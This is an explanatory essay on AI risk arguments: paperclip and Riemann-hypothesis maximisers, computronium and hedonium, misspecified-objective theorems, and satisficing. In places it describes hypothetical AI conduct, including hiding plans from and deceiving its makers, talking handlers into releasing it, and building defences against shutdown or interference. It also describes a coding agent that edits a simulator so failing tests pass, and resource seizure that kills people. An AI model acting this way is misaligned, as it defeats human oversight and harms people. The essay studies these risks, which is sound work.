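# AI that converts matter into computers or into happy minds: the risk argument examined

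## What the scenario is and where it came from

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss thought experiments in which a machine uses up a planet while carrying out an ordinary-sounding instruction. In one, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns the Earth into computers, killing everyone on it. In another, people ask an AI to make the total amount of happiness as large as possible. Human bodies produce happiness inefficiently, so the AI replaces them with machines that feel pleasure, then builds more of these machines out of everything else within reach. In both cases, the AI does what its instruction literally asks, without malfunctioning or acting out of spite, but it has far more power than the people who gave the instruction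 had imagined.

### The basic terms

An AI's *objective* (also called a utility function or reward function) is a rule that scores outcomes. An AI that optimises an objective picks the actions it expects to score highest. A *maximiser* is an agent that always does this, however high its score already is.

Suppose the objective counts paperclips and the AI has two plans. The first yields one million clips for certain, after which the factory closes. The second invests the money in more factories, with a 90 per cent chance of ten million clips and a 10 per cent chance of none. The second plan's expected score is 0.9 × 10 million, or nine million, so an AI that maximises the expected count chooses it. A human manager with an order for one million clips would choose the first. The manager also cares about things the count leaves out, such as staying solvent and keeping on good terms with the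 neighbours. The count is a *proxy objective*, a target the AI optimises that only approximates what its designers want.

A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues to help achieve another goal. In the first case, the AI's final goal is to answer the Riemann hypothesis, and building computers is an instrumental goal.

The last term is *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which do things no individual can do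 but are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Social skills matter in this scenario because an AI that tries to convert a planet will meet people who object.

### Matter as a means and matter as the end

The two opening cases differ in what the converted matter is for. The Riemann AI's objective doesn't reward building computers; they are useful only because they may help it find an answer. This material is usually called *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as much as physics or technology allows. Mathematics is the clearest example, but according to Alignment Forum's *Computronium*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for AI safety research, an AI with any of many other goals would also build it under two conditions. The extra computing must make the AI better at reaching its goal, and building the computronium must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal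 better in some other way.

An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would turn matter into paperclips as an end in itself, after first building mines, factories and computers for planning as means. An AI that maximises happiness would likewise turn matter into its end product, *hedonium*, which is computing matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Hedonium might look much like computronium, but it would run a different program and the AI would have a different reason for building it. The happiness case also presupposes that a computation can feel something, which philosophers of mind dispute.

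This distinction affects when the conversion would stop. A tool is no longer useful once the job is done, so an AI with a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have no reason to build another computer. An AI scored on the number of paperclips or the amount of pleasure has no such stopping point, because each further tonne of matter raises the score. Whether a given kind of matter is a means or an end depends on the objective, however, and some people have valued computronium for itself. The *Computronium* entry mentions the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the early views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake might welcome the conversion of all matter into a thinking machine.

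### From Minsky to the paperclips

Stories about wishes that come true too literally are far older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, cites King Midas and the genies of folklore, and says the idea had been applied to AI by 1947, in the story "With Folded Hands". A reader commenting on the guide pointed out that fictional genies cheat deliberately, to prove a point about rash wishes, whereas this kind of AI pursues only its stated goal and the damage to everything the goal leaves out is a side effect.

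The mathematical version is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the attribution is second-hand. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky had once suggested it, while Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names him only as a possible source. There is better testimony for a similar example. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from about 1990 with Minsky, who was then chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. He compared this to an infant, for whom learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In both examples, the subgoal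 is vastly bigger than the goal it serves. Drexler wrote this down some 25 years after the conversation, so the wording may not be Minsky's.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the Riemann case, in which the AI uses the whole solar system as raw material and exterminates humanity as a by-product. He considered it an example of a more general error, the "subgoal stomp", in which an instrumental goal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve, and he described two ways this could happen.

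In the first way, the AI's real goal is to fulfil people's requests, and solving the Riemann hypothesis is a step towards that. The AI fails to foresee that dismantling the solar system would kill the person who asked. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see the problem. He also argued that if mistakes of this type were a serious danger, researchers would first see plenty of small ones in the laboratory. In the second way, programmers make the proof itself the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. The programmers themselves want the proof for other reasons, which require somebody to be alive to hear the answer, and they would not kill six billion people to get it. If they give the AI the goal without those reasons, becoming more intelligent will not lead it to adopt them. Yudkowsky thought anyone who did this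 with the Riemann hypothesis would be almost unbelievably stupid and reckless, but he also thought that subtler versions of the same mistake were common among people who hoped to control an AI by giving it one firm order.

Bostrom used the example of a paperclip-making AI in a 2003 paper. Yudkowsky also used paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list in March of that year. Bostrom first used the example to argue that an artificial mind need not share human motives. Its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he wrote that if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system, a superintelligence might transform first the Earth and then growing portions of space into facilities for making paperclips. He then described a subtler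 failure, closer to the happiness case, in which an outcome that people today might judge desirable turns out to be a false utopia that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

The examples were meant only to show that great intelligence does not by itself bring decent goals, and that a goal that is harmless when a weak agent pursues it can be lethal when a strong one does. Neither author was predicting that an AI would be given these particular goals. Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody cares about them, and called his whole treatment a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. The paper concluded that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology, and that humanity would probably run the least risk by building one as soon as possible, with great care over its goals.

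Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the first of these claims into the *orthogonality thesis*: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He combined it with *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. In a well-known objection, reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that gloomy writers on AI project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. That point is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, so his real disagreement with Bostrom is about instrumental convergence. Pinker concludes that a clever machine would have no particular urge to take over. Bostrom's answer is that it needs no such urge, since almost any goal gives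 it a reason to gather resources.

### Three kinds of malignant failure

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the older examples in a classification of AI failures. Most AI projects that fail do so harmlessly, because the product does not work. A *malignant* failure is one that ends in existential catastrophe, which EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a failure allows no second attempt, and it can happen only after the builders have succeeded in producing an agent of unprecedented competence. *Superintelligence 12* compares it to typing the wrong address into a satellite navigation device, which then guides the car very competently to the wrong place, whereas a device that is wired wrongly probably will not work at all.

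*Perverse instantiation* is Bostrom's term for satisfying a stated goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. For instance, an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom agrees that an AI this intelligent would know what its makers meant. But its final goal is to make people happy, so knowing its makers' intentions is useful to it only insofar as it helps achieve that goal.

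*Infrastructure profusion* is Bostrom's term for turning much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves some goal, sacrificing humanity's future in the process. The Riemann and paperclip cases are both examples. Bostrom argued that even a goal with an upper limit might not prevent this, because an AI can never be perfectly certain that it has reached the limit and could keep using resources to become more certain. In a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of this style of reply. Possibilities that look outlandish might become likely once a superintelligence is choosing among them, but he saw no agreed standard for deciding whether they would.

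*Mind crime* covers harm done inside the computer. An AI might simulate human beings in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, study them to learn psychology, and then delete them. A commenter on the reading-group guide questions whether this belongs on the list, since it need not stop actual humans from carrying on with their lives and could happen more than once. That seems right as a point about definitions, though it doesn't make the deletions any less bad. A planet's worth of computronium could run a very large number of simulated minds, whatever the AI built it for.

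The categories overlap. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation. The happiness case falls under both, because the AI produces "happiness" in a way nobody intended and then converts all available matter to produce as much of it as possible.

### The four links

All these cases rest on one argument, which has four links:

1. The objective is wrong. The AI optimises a proxy that leaves out something people care about, possibly including their survival.
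2. Pursuing the objective calls for ever more resources, either as tools or as material for the end product.
3. The AI is able to take those resources and convert them.
4. Nothing in its goal or its situation protects humans, who consist of usable matter and depend on more of it for food, air and warmth.

Danaher's reconstruction of Bostrom's reasoning has much the same steps in a different order. The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each has a 50 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen. At 90 per cent each, it is about two in three. These figures only illustrate how the steps combine, and no one has measured the actual probabilities.

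The third link assumes that the AI is powerful enough to prevail over everyone who tries to stop it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would plan better than its opponents and could invent technologies they lack. Even on an isolated computer with only a text connection, it might talk its handlers into releasing it. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave rivals no time to catch up. He therefore judged it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled. Nobody had built such a system, and his judgement could be wrong even if the other three links hold. If an AI had the same paperclip objective but only modest abilities, its owners would switch it off when it ordered too much wire.

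## How a misspecified objective leads to extreme outcomes

Suppose an AI has 100 units of electricity to divide between a town's paperclip factory and its hospital, and its only objective is to maximise the number of boxes of paperclips produced. The factory has diminishing returns. With n units of power it makes 1,000 × √n boxes, so 50 units produce 7,071 boxes, 99 produce 9,950 and 100 produce 10,000. Taking the hospital's last unit raises output by only half a per cent. A human manager would leave that unit with the hospital, but the AI takes it because doing so increases output and its objective gives no weight to the hospital's needs.

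The hospital doesn't appear in the AI's score, so the AI would accept any loss of patients for any gain in boxes, even with no hostility towards the hospital. If the hospital had its own generator, the AI would have no reason to interfere with it. If the factory's workers fell ill without a hospital and output dropped, the AI would keep the wards running as long as that produced more boxes. An optimiser pushes a variable missing from its score to an extreme when that variable uses resources that could raise the score and contributes too little to the score itself. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth quotes Stuart Russell as saying that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

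When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Economists call this milder form of the problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first, trying to publish more improves the research. Then staff start to neglect qualities the number doesn't capture, such as originality, and publish many variations on the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

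### When leaving something out is costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stated this pattern as a theorem, first presented in 2020. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum value and uses resources, which are limited. The AI's objective depends on only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because the others are hard to measure. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table shows one possible path. The starting values are illustrative, and no value can fall below zero.

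| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Halfway along, the score and the true value have both risen, so the designers would be delighted. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

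Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

They then found two conditions under which any incomplete objective must eventually make things arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either require more resources than are available or make the world undesirable, which diminishing returns will often ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. When both conditions hold, designers cannot prevent this outcome by measuring different attributes or using a different optimisation method.

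Neth thinks these conditions are flawed in two ways. He imagines a world with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, whose true value is x + y. Neither attribute can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. An AI told to maximise happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty could not fall below zero. So the first condition alone doesn't guarantee harm. It also excludes every scale of value that has a worst possible level, though optimisation can do damage on such a scale too.

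He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which it sits at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that complete optimisation leaves the world worse than it was at the start. The condition fits the conversion of a planet well. If the omitted attribute is the number of living people, its minimum is zero, and anyone who thinks that no quantity of paperclips could make up for human extinction has accepted Actual Balance. The condition is easier to dispute if pleasure replaces paperclips, and some utilitarians do dispute it.

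These results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and a weak optimiser might never go far enough to do harm. They also assume that more of any attribute always uses resources, which excludes cases where one attribute supports another, as when a hospital keeps a factory's workers healthy. The NeurIPS summary of referees' opinions on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) praised the paper for formalising an important issue in a new way but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems.

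Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that either of two changes would help. If the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, raising its score makes people better off. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the objective, each time choosing the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. This works only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. Neth objects that both remedies require tracking the omitted attributes, which people left out because they could not measure them. The speed requirement looks even harder to meet with a superintelligence, and the second remedy also requires that the AI let people change its objective.

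### Catastrophe through competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI about human preferences to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

Their results, published in March 2026, concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train an AI to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the AI free to use methods the designer would never have allowed.

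The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, a way of behaving that contains no information about the world or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the expected value of the best uninformed policy the *contemporary value* and treat it as roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

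For the second baseline, they imagine a superintelligent robot that optimises a reward function chosen without any information about human preferences. The robot understands the world very well and rearranges it to fit an arbitrary pattern. The best expected value obtainable this way is the *primordial value*, which they assume is far below the contemporary value. An AI's performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

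This definition requires only that an AI do much worse than one that acts at random, and does not mention deaths or planets. The gap between the baselines is also an assumption, which the paper supports with examples. In one, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. An agent that typed at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a highly capable agent scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which account for most outages, and then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would create a serious risk of a large blackout. Designers can usually patch a failure of this kind once they have seen it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

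### How many bits a safe objective needs

Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the information about human preferences that the objective must carry if the AI is to stay above the threshold. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles one yes-or-no question with even odds. If developers train a reward model on people's choices, the model cannot contain more bits about their preferences than the data do. In simplified notation, the limit is:

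bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ B + s/2)

T is the safety threshold, B is the primordial value and s is the standard deviation of the result behind it. The *attainability* p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the figure for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

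D(a ‖ b) = a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A toy case in the paper shows how this happens. Each of infinitely many possible outcomes is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the threshold is 0.5. The case assumes that most policies are safe, so an AI acting at random does well. A capable AI instead takes the attainable outcome that ranks highest under its objective. If the ranking is unrelated to safety, that outcome has only a one in a thousand chance of being safe.

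Now sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers have to write the objective before anyone knows which, so it needs a good chance of having a safe outcome at the top of every group. Raising the chance from 0.001 to 0.5 in one group costs

D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 ≈ 4 bits.

For a million groups, the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The general theorem includes the extra s/2, which weakens the limit to about 2 million bits in this case.

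Half a megabyte is roughly the text of a novel, and a company could easily collect that much information about what people prefer. The requirement isn't prohibitive, though having enough bits wouldn't guarantee safety, because they might be the wrong ones. The pessimistic conclusion needs far more extreme numbers, and attainability affects the result much more than the share of safe outcomes does. If attainability is one in a billion, the toy limit is half a gigabyte, and if it is one in a trillion, the limit is half a terabyte. Cutting the share of safe outcomes from one in a thousand to one in a billion only raises the number of bits needed per group from 4 to 14.

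Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases are extreme. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any one record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the objective would have to specify millions or billions of them, and designers can't supply millions of terabytes. But the designers only need to pick out some safe outcome. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, that takes about ten bits, however long the records are. It would take terabytes only if safe records were almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since nearly every random string of data is noise, but a short rule could exclude most of the noise. The theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

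### Similar outcomes and gentler optimisation

The assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is terrible would reveal nothing about another that differs from it by a single email. Human preferences aren't like that. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in their second theorem by dividing outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a given cell.

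They think this helps very little. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome, and the limit stays the same. But that condition matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, so the limit in the toy case falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. If a cell were as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could almost always reach it, and the limit would be a few bits.

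Human preferences probably lie in between, because similar futures usually have similar value but no short phrase covers everything people care about. Marklund and colleagues admit that their cells are unlikely ever to describe reality exactly, and they leave a fuller treatment to later work. The theorems hold given their premises, but to predict what a real AI would do, we would also need to estimate attainability for sensibly chosen cells, and the researchers offer only a rough guess.

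Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, gives more reason for hope. The AI starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. A number, λ, sets how much weight the AI gives its score relative to the penalty. Suppose the mixture contains ten equally likely policies, and the objective gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. The AI picks the favoured policy 23 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when λ is 10.

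The theorem is that, however few bits the designers can supply, some objective within that budget and some setting of λ will beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but gives no method for finding it, and the gain could be minute. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. A restrained AI will also miss some of the discoveries people wanted a superintelligence for. Marklund and colleagues suggest avoiding that loss by updating the objective while the AI works, but they have not proved that this prevents catastrophe.

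### Would a superintelligence know what we meant?

The AI in these theorems knows everything relevant about its environment and still goes wrong. Many critics find this absurd. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the dispute to a 2002 book by Bill Hibbard, which proposed programming future superintelligences to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might measure happiness by counting smiles and fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Heylighen reports that Hibbard and later critics, including Richard Loosemore and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, answered that an AI that reduced happiness to smileys would hardly be intelligent, let alone superintelligent. In their view, a machine able to outwit every government should also understand a simple request.

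The usual reply rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A maximiser has a model of the world, which predicts what each action would lead to, and an objective, which scores the predictions. Improving the model need not change the objective. An AI built to maximise the number of smiling faces might correctly predict that its plans would horrify its makers and hide the plans from them, much as a con artist uses an understanding of what victims want to deceive them.

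I think the reply refutes the claim that a superintelligence *must* do what people meant, but it doesn't show that a real one would do anything else. The orthogonality thesis is a conceptual claim about which agents are possible, and the fact that an agent is possible is little evidence that developers are likely to build it. The critics could also argue that if the AI will understand human intentions so well, developers could try to make following those intentions its goal. Developers would then have to get the AI to care about the intentions themselves and not some proxy for them, such as the approval of whoever is giving the orders.

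Heylighen goes further and argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated in practice. An agent in a complicated world faces too many possible sequences of events to examine them all. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10^88 sequences. Living things use their values to decide what deserves attention. Language models learn to predict text written by people, and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, such a model would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

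The argument about complexity would also rule out Deep Blue, which had the single goal of winning at chess and succeeded after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. It needed good shortcuts, but it didn't need humane values to find them. Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, since they clearly absorb a great deal of ordinary morality from text. But he accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss, which is the kind of harmful instrumental goal that plausibility was supposed to filter out. He relies on further training to prevent this.

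### When training supplies the goal

The dispute looks different for current AI systems because nobody writes down their goals. The programmers in the Riemann hypothesis story typed in a final goal, whereas developers of current systems adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well. Any goals the network ends up with are a product of that process. The editor of the weekly Alignment Newsletter, who worked at DeepMind, said that maximising expected utility was "not a great choice" as a model of what AI systems will be like by default.

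Training can still go wrong in two ways. The reward may be a poor proxy, as in the theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Or the reward may be fine, but the agent learns a different goal that coincided with it during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and kept chopping as fast as possible in places where this destroyed the forest.

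The information theorem covers learned rewards as well as written ones, because a reward model can contain only the information in its training data. How the theorem applies to the finished system is less clear, because developers usually stop training and then deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it is no longer explicitly optimising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work. The theorems describe such a system only if it behaves as though it were pursuing a consequentialist objective.

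### Does ordinary misalignment become catastrophic?

Thorstad accepts that trained systems will have slightly wrong goals. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He argues in a June 2026 paper that an AI would need a far more serious fault to cause a catastrophe. The fault could be what he calls *catastrophic underweighting*, where the AI assigns much less disvalue than it should to humanity losing control of its future. It could also be *rapid swamping*, where the AI values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. He finds no convincing argument that ordinary errors grow into either.

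He points out that the examples of goal misgeneralisation mostly come from very simple agents. A system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge has had much broader training than one trained only on keys and chests, so its mistakes should be fewer and smaller. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

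The GPT-4o test is weak evidence. Typing a goal into a conversation does not make it the model's goal, and an AI that had the bad goal and understood the situation would give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad notes that a misaligned system could have reasons to deceive people about its goals. His main argument is better, and Neth's world of happiness and beauty can illustrate it, because a moderate error in the weights does moderate damage there. The best feasible total is 6.64. If the AI gives beauty 90 per cent of its proper weight, the total falls by less than 0.01. If it gives beauty only a tenth of its proper weight, the total is still about 5.05 and some beauty remains.

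The best reply is that some errors are large even though they look minor to whoever makes them. An objective can leave something out, the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. Or it can include everything but value it linearly, so that the billionth unit of a good counts for as much as the first. Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 1 and the loss of human control at −10^24. The paperclips would outweigh even this enormous penalty if the AI could use a thousandth of the Earth's iron. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and roughly a third of that is iron, enough for some 2 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips. Whether one good quickly outweighs everything else under a linear objective therefore depends mainly on how much matter the AI can reach. An objective in which extra paperclips soon stopped counting for much would avoid the problem.

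The record so far also offers limited reassurance, because the agents in the experiments with keys and trees had no opportunity to take control of anything important and so could not have displayed the failure that Thorstad wants to see. Developers cannot safely train an AI in a real situation where it could take over and nobody could stop it, so in that situation it will always be extrapolating from cases where the stakes were lower.

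Thorstad could correctly answer that this shows how people might fail to foresee a catastrophe, but not that one is likely. Neither the theorems nor the experiments give a reason to expect training on human text to produce a goal that is linear, unlimited and indifferent to people. They show that an AI with such a goal would be dangerous, and that greater intelligence would not by itself correct the goal.

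## Why a goal can call for ever more computing

Bostrom doubted that ordering a fixed number of paperclips would prevent infrastructure profusion, although it sounds much safer than ordering as many as possible. Whether an AI would keep building computers to fill such an order depends on what the computers are for and the resources needed to build them.

### What the computers are for

The most obvious use of more computing is planning. It lets a paperclip AI compare more factory layouts, forecast the price of steel and design machines that waste less wire. In the Riemann case, planning is almost the whole task, since the AI has to search for a proof.

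An AI can also use computers to check its work, since any of the cameras, counters and records it relies on could be faulty. In his IEET commentary, Danaher describes Bostrom's example of an AI that has apparently finished making its paperclips, but builds a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

A goal can also call for more computing to protect against interference. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less. It could seize the circuit that delivers the reward and fix the signal at its highest level, which researchers call *wireheading*. A power cut or a technician could still end the signal, so the AI would have a reason to build defences and the computers to run them. Suppose it discounts reward by 5 per cent a year. Everything after the first century is then worth 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent,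 of the total. Because the AI has no other use for matter, even that small share is a reason to turn more of it into defences and computers.

Finally, the product may itself be a computation, as hedonium would be, in which case twice the hardware runs twice as much of it.

### Diminishing returns

Tools are different, because each extra one usually helps less than the one before. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 1,000 tonnes of metal to divide between clips and computers. With c tonnes of computers, it wastes a fraction 0.1/c of the remaining metal. One tonne of computers leads to 899 tonnes of clips, ten tonnes to 980, and 100 tonnes to 899 again. The AI therefore stops at ten tonnes of computers. With a million tonnes of metal, it would build only about 316 tonnes of computers.

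An AI that makes paperclips stops building computers once the metal is more useful as paperclips. This limits the number of computers but doesn't protect people nearby, since the AI still uses all the metal.

An AI whose only goal is a proof, or a finished batch of clips, has no better use for matter than turning it into computers. Each new computer helps less than the last but still helps a little, so diminishing returns alone never stop such an AI. They can stop it only if adding computers also has a drawback. Living things always face such a drawback. A sea squirt larva swims about with a simple brain until it finds a rock, then attaches itself there for life and digests part of the brain, which uses energy and is no longer much help.

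### Exactly one million paperclips

Suppose an AI scores 1 if it makes exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes what looks like a million and counts them, with a one-in-a-million chance that the count is wrong. If the goal were at least a million, the AI could make some spare clips in case it had miscounted, which is why Bostrom's AI keeps making more. But when the goal is exactly a million, one extra clip means failure, so the AI has to check its count instead.

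Each time the AI doubles its checking, it halves the chance of an undetected error. If checking has no downside for the AI, more is always better. A trillion times as much checking would cut the chance from about one in a million to about one in a million trillion, and the AI would still gain by doubling it again.

Now suppose that each doubling loses a billionth of the goal's value. The first doubling removes half of the original risk, a gain of 500 billionths, and each later one gains half as much as the one before. The ninth gains about 1.95 billionths, but the tenth would gain only 0.98 billionths, slightly less than the loss, so the AI stops after nine. If the first check took one second, the AI does about eight and a half minutes of checking. Assuming a fixed loss per doubling is generous, because the tenth doubling involves 512 times as much extra work as the first. If the loss also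 doubles each time, the AI stops after five.

The limit on the order does help, because the AI can never gain more than a millionth of the goal's value by checking. A very small downside is therefore enough to make a planet-sized computer not worth building. Sometimes that downside already exists. If building the computer had a one in 100,000 chance of provoking people into destroying the clips, the expected loss would be ten times the most the AI could gain. A superintelligence with nothing to fear from people would not face this risk, so its designers would have to put a penalty into the objective.

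They could also put a time limit on the goal. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil as features that make huge investments less worthwhile. If the score depends on the number of clips at noon on Friday, nothing the AI does after that can change it, although the AI may still take whatever it can use before noon. Discounting future benefits is a weaker limit. If the benefit of checking arrived only after a century and the AI discounted it by 5 per cent a year, the AI would stop after two doublings at the flat price. With no price, it would carry on, because the discounted benefit would still be greater than zero.

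Readers of the guide proposed hard limits on the AI's energy use, its computing cycles and the area it may touch. An energy limit would have to include the energy that other machines and people use on the AI's behalf, or the AI could stay within it by hiring contractors to do the work.

### Satisficing

A more ambitious remedy is to change how the AI chooses. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting a good enough result instead of looking for the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs only enough energy to survive the night. An AI could likewise accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

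A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success can still allow an AI to choose an enormous plan over a modest one. *Soft optimizer*, an encyclopedia article on AI that limits its own efforts, gives the example of an AI whose task is to produce at least one pink car. The rule would also accept a plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance of producing one, however much matter the plan used.

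Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* went further. Whatever the score measures, a maximiser in charge will produce at least as high an expected score as a satisficer would. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy that would meet its target could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting that carry out the strategy. This might be easier for an AI that can rewrite its own code.

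One of his readers supplied an example. Sally is content with an expected nine paperclips, and she enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer, she knows she'll accept the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, which is below her target. The only plan that meets the target is to turn herself into a maximiser before the toss, because she will then hold out for ten, which raises her expected winnings to nine.

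Another reader pointed out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite anything if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, because she can plan to refuse the nine. In this game, though, that plan makes her behave just as a maximiser would.

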